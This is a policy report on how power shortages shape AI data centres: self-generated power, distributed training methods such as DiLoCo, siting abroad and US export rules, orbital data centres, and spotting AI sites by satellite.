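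Pipeline costs help to explain why data centres that generate their own power are large. The developer of a campus at Sweetwater, Texas, has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile pipeline extension, most of which would be the same for a smaller site. The spare generators and maintenance crews at a large plant can also serve more buildings.

Air-pollution rules have the opposite effect, because a plant that stays below certain emission limits gets a simpler review. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a fairly clean gas plant reaches the main federal limit at around 260 MW. In its first applications, Project Jupiter split its generators into two plants on the same campus, each just under the limit.

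Some self-powered sites are smaller. Amazon's data centre at Hilliard, Ohio, has 73 MW of fuel cells, and Nebius, a cloud company that supplies Microsoft, plans 328 MW of fuel cells in New Jersey. Suppliers sell engines as small as 0.5 MW and can deliver compressed gas by truck while a site waits for its pipeline. A company could use this equipment to run many small, scattered sites, though it would probably pay more per megawatt for fuel, maintenance and spare machines.

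## Does scarce power split training across many sites?

A company that can't get 1 GW in one place could look for 100 MW at each of ten sites. It could easily use those sites to run finished models, but a large training run is harder to split because it is a single job whose chips must keep exchanging results. Google already trains models across several data centres, and Microsoft has built a fibre network to do so across state lines. But so far, companies short of power have mostly built bigger campuses in places where they can get it, and the sites they have linked are also very large.

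### Why training prefers one site

A model is a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the usual training method, data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model. Each group processes part of a batch of text and works out how to change each parameter so that the model predicts that text better. The groups average their proposed changes, update all the copies and go on to the next batch. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) point out in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that every group has to wait for the slowest, so one chip that runs 10 per cent slow delays the whole run by 10 per cent.

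If the model has one trillion parameters and the change to each takes two bytes, a full update is 2 terabytes (TB). The groups usually average it in two rounds, first passing pieces of the update along to add them up, then passing the totals back to everyone. With N groups, each one sends 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N times the size of the update. That is 2 TB for two groups, 3.5 TB for eight and almost 4 TB for a large number. Sending 4 TB, or 32 terabits, in one second takes a connection of 32 terabits per second (Tbps).

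The table shows how long 4 TB would take to transfer at connection speeds from two Epoch AI articles, *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* and *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

| Connection | Speed | Time to send 4 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Home internet upload | 60 million bits per second (Mbps) | 6 days |
| Business internet | 10 billion bits per second (Gbps) | 53 minutes |
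| One dedicated pair of optical fibres | 51.2 Tbps | 0.6 seconds |

A single fibre pair could therefore carry the exchange in under a second, while an ordinary internet connection would leave the chips idle almost all the time. Distance adds a further delay. According to Patel and colleagues, light in glass fibre takes 43 milliseconds to travel from one American coast to the other and back. Chips that share the work of running one copy of the model must exchange data far more often than once per batch, so engineers keep each copy within a site and send only the changes over long distances.

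The groups can also average less often. If each step takes one second, averaging every 100 steps lowers the mean traffic from 32 Tbps to 0.32 Tbps. But each exchange still transfers 4 TB, so the connection must be just as fast unless the groups spread the transfer over many steps.

### DiLoCo and the cost of fewer exchanges

Researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known low-communication method, DiLoCo, in 2023. All sites start with the same model. Each trains its own copy on different data for a set number of steps, then measures how much each parameter has changed. The sites average these changes and update the shared model using the average and some momentum from earlier rounds. Each site then starts again from the updated model. Epoch AI reports that the researchers could wait up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

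The loss in quality grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI calculates from later experiments that going from one copy to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times as much computing as a run at a single site. The extra computing is a problem for a company short of electricity, because on the same chips 50 per cent more computing takes 50 per cent more energy.

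Newer versions of DiLoCo try to reduce both the traffic and the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends them in turn while training continues, which lowers peak traffic as well as the average. It needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism when numbers are rounded to 4 bits. Factored Gossip DiLoCo replaces part of the exact averaging with approximate mixing, which works better when there are delays, but its tests covered only models of up to about a billion parameters.

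*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of DiLoCo in which sites no longer wait for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the combined result. If one site fails, the others carry on and it catches up later.

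Decoupled DiLoCo caused little loss of quality in tests. With eight copies of a 9-billion-parameter model, it averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for conventional training. It scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower on images across the three model sizes in that comparison. But with a 2-billion-parameter model trained on much more data, it scored slightly higher than conventional training on both text and images. The largest of these models had less than a hundredth of the parameters in the trillion-parameter example, so how well the method would work at the frontier remains uncertain.

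The saving in bandwidth was much larger. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one-second steps. To keep the chips busy 90 per cent of the time, conventional training needed 183 Gbps and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3 Gbps. With steps of the same length, a trillion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo would need about 200 times as much, or 600 Gbps, which is about 1 per cent of what one fibre pair can carry.

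Google has also tried the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional training, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve far more bandwidth.

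Decoupled DiLoCo is designed mainly to cope with broken hardware. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average, a chip broke roughly every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight copies of the model kept 88 per cent of the computing time productive, against 58 per cent for a conventional system that could continue without the broken chips. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) describes another use, training on idle chips across Google's data centres. A company might therefore adopt such methods even if it had plenty of power.

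### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

The most detailed public design for splitting a giant run uses conventional training rather than DiLoCo. Epoch AI asked whether this could work across 23 sites in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, with a total of 10 GW. It chose locations beside existing gas plants that each have 300 to 800 MW to spare because they stand idle for much of the year. One plant, in Maryland, generates only 2 per cent of the electricity it could. About 4,800 km of fibre would join the sites in a ring.

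Epoch AI considered a hypothetical training run on 3.7 million Nvidia chips, operating at 30 per cent of peak speed for 100 days. That comes to 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run at the time. Training would use batches of 1.1 billion tokens and update the model's 72 trillion parameters about 1.8 million times, or once every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI wanted exchanging data between sites to lengthen the run by no more than 5 per cent, which leaves about a quarter of a second for each exchange.

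At two bytes per parameter, each update is 144 TB. The data travel both ways round the ring, so each link carries about one full update in each direction. At 6,000 Tbps this takes 0.19 seconds, plus 0.024 seconds for the signal to cover the distance. Even if all the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1 per cent of the $90 billion Epoch AI allows for the buildings, and the chips would cost another $150 billion. Most of the fibre budget goes on digging trenches, so adding capacity is cheap once a company has a route.

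The result depends heavily on batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from published experiments. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the 10 GW run had to use batches that small, each would take only 0.27 seconds to process. Exchanges of 0.22 seconds would then make the run about 80 per cent longer, unless the company bought a faster network or overlapped the exchanges with other work. Low-communication training could also help.

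Power is the other weak point. Epoch AI concedes that these particular plants probably couldn't lend so much capacity. The plants also run when demand on the grid is highest, so the data centres beside them would have to cut back at those times. A split run may cope with this better than a single campus, because the company can shift work to sites that still have power. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a run's computing capacity quadrupled at intervals, as if idle chips became free at night. The run finished in 62 per cent of the time the permanent chips would have taken alone. They did not test whether training could follow spare electricity in the same way.

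Epoch AI thinks the 10 GW run is technically feasible, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. Long links add points of failure and make the software more complicated. Spreading training across sites would also require building permits in many places and permission to lay fibre across state lines. A single campus suits any future training method, including one that needs more communication. Above about 10 GW, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a group of linked sites, each with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

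On-site generation has strengthened the case for single campuses since then. When Epoch AI published the design, it knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. Amazon's permit at GW Ranch now allows about 5 GW. A company that can generate that much power at one site can put off splitting its training runs across several.

### What Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have done

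Google has the longest public record of multi-site training. *Gemini*, its paper on the first Gemini models, describes how the company synchronised chips across several data centres during training. Its 2025 technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, again describes conventional data parallelism, this time across groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres.

Google did not disclose the distances, but they may have been short. Patel and colleagues found that three of Google's sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs are about 15 miles apart, with a fourth about 50 miles away. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighbouring buildings, and its central estimate is that they used only 40 MW. One site could have supplied that, so Google probably didn't split the run because of a power shortage. It may have used chips where it already had them.

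Less is known about OpenAI. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 as a model trained across several data centres, but the company's announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5*, mentions only Microsoft "supercomputers" and does not give their number or location.

Microsoft gives scarce power as a reason for linking its sites. In November 2025 it announced a dedicated network between its Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the availability of land and power has made it necessary to spread the work. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) says the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility.

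Neither announcement names a model that Microsoft trained across both campuses. The first chips in Wisconsin started running five months later. By Epoch AI's estimates, the two campuses together had about 1 GW in July, less than Colossus 2 alone. The link will matter more once Wisconsin reaches its planned size. The two campuses would then have about 2.9 GW, more than Epoch AI expects any single site to have by 2028.

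Microsoft has also split its computing across sites while still relying on the grid. It chose Atlanta partly because utility power there is reliable, and it saved money by not installing on-site generation for the AI chips.

These cases show that conventional training works across nearby data centres, and Microsoft clearly expects it to work across states. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. But Epoch AI's 23-site network is far beyond anything a company has documented.

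### Training over the public internet

Some developers pool chips over the public internet instead of using private fibre. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used by the largest projects of this kind has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At the end of 2025, these projects still used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier runs.

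*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run up to March 2026, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much.

Each participant in the Covenant run had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates over connections of at most 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. The exchanges were this short because the software compressed the updates more than 146-fold. As a result, the chips were working about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet that trained a model a seventh of the size.

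Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. Meta trained its model in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did worse on several other tests, and Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models also differ in their data and training recipes. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, so a model that performs at its level is years behind the frontier.

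Anyone with suitable chips could join, but the run was small. The system accepted updates from at most 20 participants in each round, and the average was 16.9. Twenty participants with the minimum of eight chips each would have had 160 chips, which would fit in three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A power shortage would not make it necessary to spread so few chips across the internet.

Covenant-72B also used only eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report came out 15 months earlier. At 20-fold growth a year, the increase would have been about 40-fold. Two runs are too few to show that the trend has slowed, but they are a reason not to project it far into the future.

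Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to stop internet training networks and that getting enough chips is the harder problem. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have completed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly enough to train a GPT-4-class model. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, enough money to buy an AI site of about 1 GW, which could handle a frontier training run in 2025. These comparisons suggest that internet training networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. But frontier training runs are also growing, so Epoch AI thinks the networks are unlikely to gather enough computing to match them this decade.

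### Linked campuses or thousands of small nodes?

Scarce power gives companies a reason to link large campuses, but hardly any reason to use thousands of small nodes. A server in an office or university can often use an existing electricity connection, but a server with eight H100s draws only about 10 kW, so it would take almost 100,000 to use 1 GW. If quality fell with the number of copies of the model, as Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests, such a network would also waste most of its electricity. Frontier developers can afford dedicated fibre, which lets them keep using conventional training without that loss. The people who train over the internet mostly want to build models without depending on a large company.

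The linked sites would still be large. The smallest of the 23 in Epoch AI's design would have 300 MW of power and hold about 280,000 H100-equivalents, 28 times Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold for reliable satellite detection. If a company spread the same chips over 1,000 sites, each would have about 9,300 H100-equivalents, just below that threshold. Epoch AI sees little benefit in such small data centres, except perhaps for concealment.

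Grid rules could push companies toward medium-sized sites. Epoch AI reports that requests for more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process, and Texas applies its large-load rules only above 75 MW. A developer could save time by making several smaller requests, and might also stay below a compute threshold that applies to a single cluster. The largest planned sites show little sign of this so far, and on-site power plants favour bigger campuses.

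Power shortages don't yet force most frontier developers to split a training run across sites, since Microsoft's Wisconsin campus alone should be big enough for the largest run that EPRI forecasts for 2028. Developers are more likely to need to split runs around 2030, but even then they might accept slower growth or build a few 5 GW campuses that generate their own power.

### Running models disperses more easily than training them

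Running a finished model at many sites is much easier than training one that way, because the copies don't have to exchange data. A company could run copies wherever it found a few megawatts. Placing them closer to users would hardly speed up the answers, so the main benefit would be access to small amounts of spare power.

Some training work can be spread out in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to improve the model. Separate copies of the model can make these attempts and be updated only occasionally. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 this way. Epoch AI reports that making the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model. Kryś and colleagues also expect this later stage of training to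 suit scattered chips. But Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

How far frontier developers will go in this direction is uncertain. Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil told Transformer for *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that this newer kind of training is still poorly understood. If reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of computing, less of the work will have to happen in one place. The smaller experiments that use much of a developer's research computing could also run separately.

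Companies still have reasons to run models in very large data centres. Microsoft designed the Fairwater campuses so it could move chips between different kinds of training and other work as demand changes. It would lose some of that flexibility if it ran its models in hundreds of small buildings that couldn't be used for a large training run.

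## Does scarce power send AI data centres abroad?

Delays in connecting to the American grid give companies a reason to build abroad, but so far most have found it easier to move to another state or buy gas engines. The largest foreign campuses, in the Gulf, owe more to their hosts' money and ambition than to American power shortages, and little of their announced capacity is known to be running. Chinese companies use foreign data centres because they have too few chips at home, where electricity is plentiful.

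### What a year's delay costs

The financial model in the Carnegie Endowment's study *The Compute Coalition* can be used to compare American delays with some of the attractions of other countries. It estimates the value of the same 100 MW data centre in ten countries, based on twelve years of revenue and costs and a resale value at the end. Each estimate averages two cases, one in which the owner waits for a grid connection and one in which the owner runs gas generators until the connection is ready. In the United States, the data centre would be worth about $10 billion.

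| Change to the American data centre | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opens one year late | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60 per cent of it | 172 |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 |

Cheap energy alone is therefore a weak reason to go abroad. The loss from delay is only about half the annual cost of the chips and buildings, because in the model the owner can buy the chips later and the revenue is postponed rather than lost.

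The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a large developer needs about 22 months to get from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates are judgements based on a handful of projects in each country, and they leave out the time spent earlier getting permission to use the land.

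The UAE ranks first in the model, 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States in second place. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Some American grid connections have already slipped by two years, according to SemiAnalysis.

However, the model assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue everywhere. A 5 per cent rise in revenue would add 8.5 per cent to its value, which is more than it would lose from a year's delay. When the Carnegie Endowment checked rental prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips, prices in most countries were within 10 per cent of one another, and South Korea's were 23 per cent higher. Even a difference of a few per cent could reverse the UAE's lead, so the ranking is a better guide to speed and cost than to where companies will earn the most.

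### A forecast that most new capacity would leave America

Around the end of 2024, the American think tank Institute for Progress predicted in its series *Compute in America* that scarce power would push AI data centres abroad much more strongly. It calculated that AI data centres worldwide could need over 130 GW of extra power by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 GW. If those trends continued, most new AI capacity would have to be built abroad. Even if the United States reserved its new power for training, most training might still have to move. The think tank saw an early sign of this in Scala, an American-owned company offering a 5 GW campus in Brazil for AI work that the United States could not power.

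The forecast was uncertain even then, because under the lowest estimate AI would need 60 per cent of the growth in American electricity generation. Two years later, there is little sign that scarce power is driving AI data centres abroad. The United States had almost three-quarters of known AI computing in May 2025 and still has the five largest sites.

One reason is that companies built their own power plants, as the Institute for Progress had recommended. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that without on-site power, American projects would take 18 months longer than they do now, about as long as German ones. In its model, that delay would cost $877 million, almost 9 per cent of the data centre's value.

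Gas generators and foreign sites are therefore partly substitutes. If American states made it much harder to get permits for on-site plants, more data centres would stay on the grid, but developers would also have a stronger reason to build abroad. The Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead "fragile", partly because of growing public opposition. Developers have coped by choosing friendly states, but legislators in some of them, including Georgia and Oklahoma, have proposed bills to block new data centres.

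In *AI Geoeconomics*, a working paper from Rice University's Baker Institute, Collins and Bronk (2025) argue that computing capacity abroad can supplement domestic capacity and help offset the slow growth of American power supply. But their main concern is competition with China for influence over other countries' computing and electricity, and they propose that American and allied export banks finance data centres and power plants together. That competition would give Washington a reason to finance them even if the American grid had spare power.

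### Customers, subsidies, capital and ambition

Some data centres would be built abroad even if American utilities could connect every project at once. Many countries' privacy or data laws require certain work to be done within their borders. Nearby data centres may also matter more in future for uses that need very fast answers, such as industrial robots and live translation.

Subsidies can be as valuable to operators as speed, but they are expensive for the host country. India offers foreign data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which the Carnegie Endowment estimates could save a 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as a year's delay costs in the United States. India could offer a similar benefit by approving projects faster, without giving up the tax revenue.

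Foreign investment doesn't necessarily lead to chips going abroad, because Gulf investors can also fund data centres outside the Gulf. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The UAE investment fund MGX is also backing a data-centre venture in France worth more than $30 billion.

A campus in Abu Dhabi also serves the UAE's aim of becoming a leader in AI as its economy moves away from oil. The government can direct state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. The UAE therefore moves quickly partly because of its ambition, which makes the two hard to separate.

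### What the hosts have promised and built

Announced capacity abroad is no more reliable a guide to what will be built than the American queues are. The table compares the main announcements with the latest evidence of progress.

| Host | Main developer or owner | Power promised (MW) | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | G42 | 5,000 | First 200 MW due by the end of 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | over 6,000 | Seeking an initial $2.5 billion |
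| Johor, Malaysia | Many operators | 2,700 by 2027, all data centres | 1,300 MW in November 2024 |

The UAE campus is the best known, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presented it as the largest project of its kind outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies. In mid-November 2026, a press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described the first 200 MW, or 4 per cent of the campus's promised 5 GW, as due that year.

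Power could eventually become scarce in the UAE too. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) says the full campus could use power equal to as much as a quarter of the country's current demand. Running all year at 5 GW, it would consume about 44 terawatt-hours. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States.

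Saudi Arabia's plans are larger but less advanced. Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah in *Gulf data centre projects press ahead despite war risks* (2026). At Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for about 80 MW, although Humain could also borrow. A Particle.news summary, *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*, mentions a Humain site of roughly 500 MW with xAI as its first customer. Google and the sovereign wealth fund have a separate $10 billion partnership, which Collins and Bronk estimate could provide between 400 MW and 1 GW.

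American export approvals were much smaller than these plans. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. Stargate Abilene in Texas uses about 2 kW for each chip of the previous model, and at that rate 35,000 chips would draw roughly 70 MW. Humain's approval covered about 6 per cent of the roughly 600,000 Nvidia processors it had said its projects would use.

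Finland's cold climate accounts for very little of its advantage. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the country's high ranking to permits that authorities process in parallel and to surplus wind generation, though its transmission lines are sometimes overloaded. Finland's AI sites must be small by American standards, since all the reported AI sites in Europe combined appear smaller than New Carlisle.

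Local researchers cited by Collins and Bronk estimate that Johor's data centres used 10 MW in early 2021 and 1,300 MW by November 2024. The estimate includes ordinary data centres, but Johor has at least one large AI site. A local investor told the *South China Morning Post* in 2025 that Chinese companies were the main clients of data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours. If so, American export controls brought more customers to Johor's data centres than American grid delays did.

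### Why Chinese companies rent chips abroad

China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, up from a third as much in 2000. The Carnegie Endowment expects China to produce only 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, measured by capacity. It concludes that China has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. More electricity would therefore add very little to China's AI computing.

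A Chinese developer can get round the chip shortage by renting Nvidia chips in a third country and using them over the internet. This was generally legal until recently. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the US export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had advised since 2009 that cloud computing was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that a supplier would have needed a licence to ship to it in China.

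### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, during the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that the site, whose location had not been public, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

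The war could erase the UAE's advantage. The Carnegie Endowment modelled a short war that delays projects by six months, raises construction costs by 10 per cent and adds insurance costing 0.5 per cent of the investment each year. The UAE would then fall 1.7 per cent behind the United States. In a long war, with twice the delay and twice the extra costs, it would fall 7.8 per cent behind and rank sixth. Even this case may be too mild, because the study cites an estimate that insurers were charging $5 million for $100 million of war cover after the fighting began, five times the rate it assumes for a long war. However, an owner might not insure the whole site.

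The attacks have also changed the design of the campus. Four people told Reuters that the UAE will now probably spread the 5 GW across the country instead of building it in one place. Officials are considering putting some buildings underground, and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned, and the first phase is expected to stay where it is.

If the UAE goes ahead, it will have AI computing abroad, spread over many sites and partly hidden from satellites, because of missiles and drones rather than scarce power. Other governments in the region may make the same decision, and a ceasefire would not necessarily reverse it.

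### The export rules in late 2026

A data centre in Abu Dhabi or Johor is under the authority of local courts, police and regulators. American courts can still give orders to an American company that owns or rents it, and American export law applies to its chips even after delivery, but American inspectors need permission to enter. The Institute for Progress says that American intelligence agencies have more power to respond to cyberattacks on sites in the United States, so a model trained abroad may be easier to steal.

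An export licence lets the United States set conditions before the chips leave. It could in principle require the buyer to admit inspectors, report who rents the chips or refuse certain customers. The 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain were conditional on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the Commerce Department did not spell these out in its announcement. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) suggests making them public.

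In July 2026 the Commerce Department gave up much of this control in the UAE. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, Amazon and xAI, no longer need licences for AI chips there. The department cited the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States. It also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, a UAE firm that had used a cryptocurrency linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC article, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the decision. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return.

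Four months later, the department tightened the rules for other countries and for Chinese customers everywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Exports to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Two neighbouring data centres in Johor can therefore face different rules if only one has an American owner.

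The other main change applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to a subsidiary of such a company. A data centre that takes on such a customer after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get one by February 17, 2027. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

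The threshold is low. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Running at 30 per cent of peak speed, they would need about seven years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

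The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's chips among linked buildings. A customer that rented from several unconnected operators might still stay below the threshold at each. The rule also depends on what exporters and operators know about their customers. Ownership can be hard to trace in Southeast Asia, where the ten largest operators have only about 30 per cent of data-centre locations, compared with two-thirds in the Gulf, according to Collins and Bronk.

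The November rule also formally repealed President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. That rule would have required American data-centre companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States and no more than a quarter outside a group of close allies. Morrison Foerster lists no similar limit among the new measures. The current rules restrict who can receive or rent American chips, but an American company can move much of its own computing abroad.

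### What leverage does the host gain?

A host government can tax a data centre, inspect it, insist on a local partner or cut off its power. The Carnegie Endowment compares this influence with that of oil exporters. If a country or group of countries could credibly threaten to shut down even a few per cent of the world's AI computing, it could seriously harm everyone who depended on that computing.

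Collins and Bronk draw a different lesson from oil, and expect American cloud companies to be harder to displace than Western oil companies were. Those companies controlled most of the world's oil until the early 1970s, when producing countries took over their operations. The new owners could keep pumping the oil. A government that seized a data centre would get chips that lose value every year, and would depend on American suppliers for replacements.

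The two comparisons apply to different stages of a project. Before delivery, the United States has more leverage because it can refuse to send the chips. Once the chips are running, the host could disrupt services or training that an American company needs immediately. The United States regains the advantage when the chips need replacing, which the Carnegie Endowment's model assumes happens every four years. The November rule also relies on this later leverage. The bureau says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by imposing new licence requirements on chips or restricting those countries' own exports to the United States.

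A third country may also have influence through the power supply. Collins and Bronk identified 147 power plants in Southeast Asia in which Chinese companies own a stake, with a combined capacity of about 34 GW. About 4 GW of this is in Malaysia, though none is in Johor. A minority stake doesn't let its owner switch off a plant, but an American company that moves abroad because grid connections at home are slow may have to check who owns the power supply there.

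### Data centres in orbit

A few companies propose to avoid the grid by putting AI chips in space. In a suitable orbit, solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time, and no utility has to approve a connection. The first satellites had little computing power. In May 2025, the Chinese company ADA Space launched twelve satellites for a planned computing network, each with less than half the peak speed of an H100 chip. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 that November.

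The larger projects began as announcements and filings. Google said in 2025 that it would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio use by American satellites, for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. Applying costs almost nothing compared with building the satellites, so an application, like a place in a grid queue, is weak evidence that anyone will build them.

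Even a small AI site in space would need large solar panels and radiators. Servers for 10,000 H100s would need about 37,500 square metres of panels, or five football pitches, if the panels turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. The radiators would have to be big because space has no air or water to carry the chips' heat away.

A company that moved its data centres to orbit would still be subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. An American company's satellites would normally remain under American law, so the US government would keep more legal authority over them than over a campus in Abu Dhabi. But inspectors could not visit the chips in orbit, so they would have to check them before launch and then rely on the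 company's records and ground stations.

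## Can a large AI site be found and its work recognised from outside?

Satellites can find a large AI data centre without its owner's permission. Scarce power makes this easier because it favours campuses of hundreds or thousands of megawatts. It is harder to tell what the computers inside are doing. A training run should make a site's electricity use rise and fall in a regular pattern. Simulations suggest that a fast enough meter could detect this pattern, but the method still needs tests at real data centres.

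### What satellites can see

From above, the main hall of a data centre looks much like a warehouse, with a flat, pale roof. Epoch AI identifies data centres by the equipment outside: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the walls, and a substation nearby. Trucks and loading bays around the edge suggest a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of two data centres.

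Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new buildings. Each pixel covers 10 metres by 10, so a building of 100,000 square metres fills about 1,000 pixels. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one set covering all of Texas would cost about $10 million. A government could afford that, but analysts or software would still have to find the data centres in the images.

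After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They then matched the buildings there with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch and much better for following the construction of known ones.

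Its example is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and what appears to be the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first said the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase, more than a year later.

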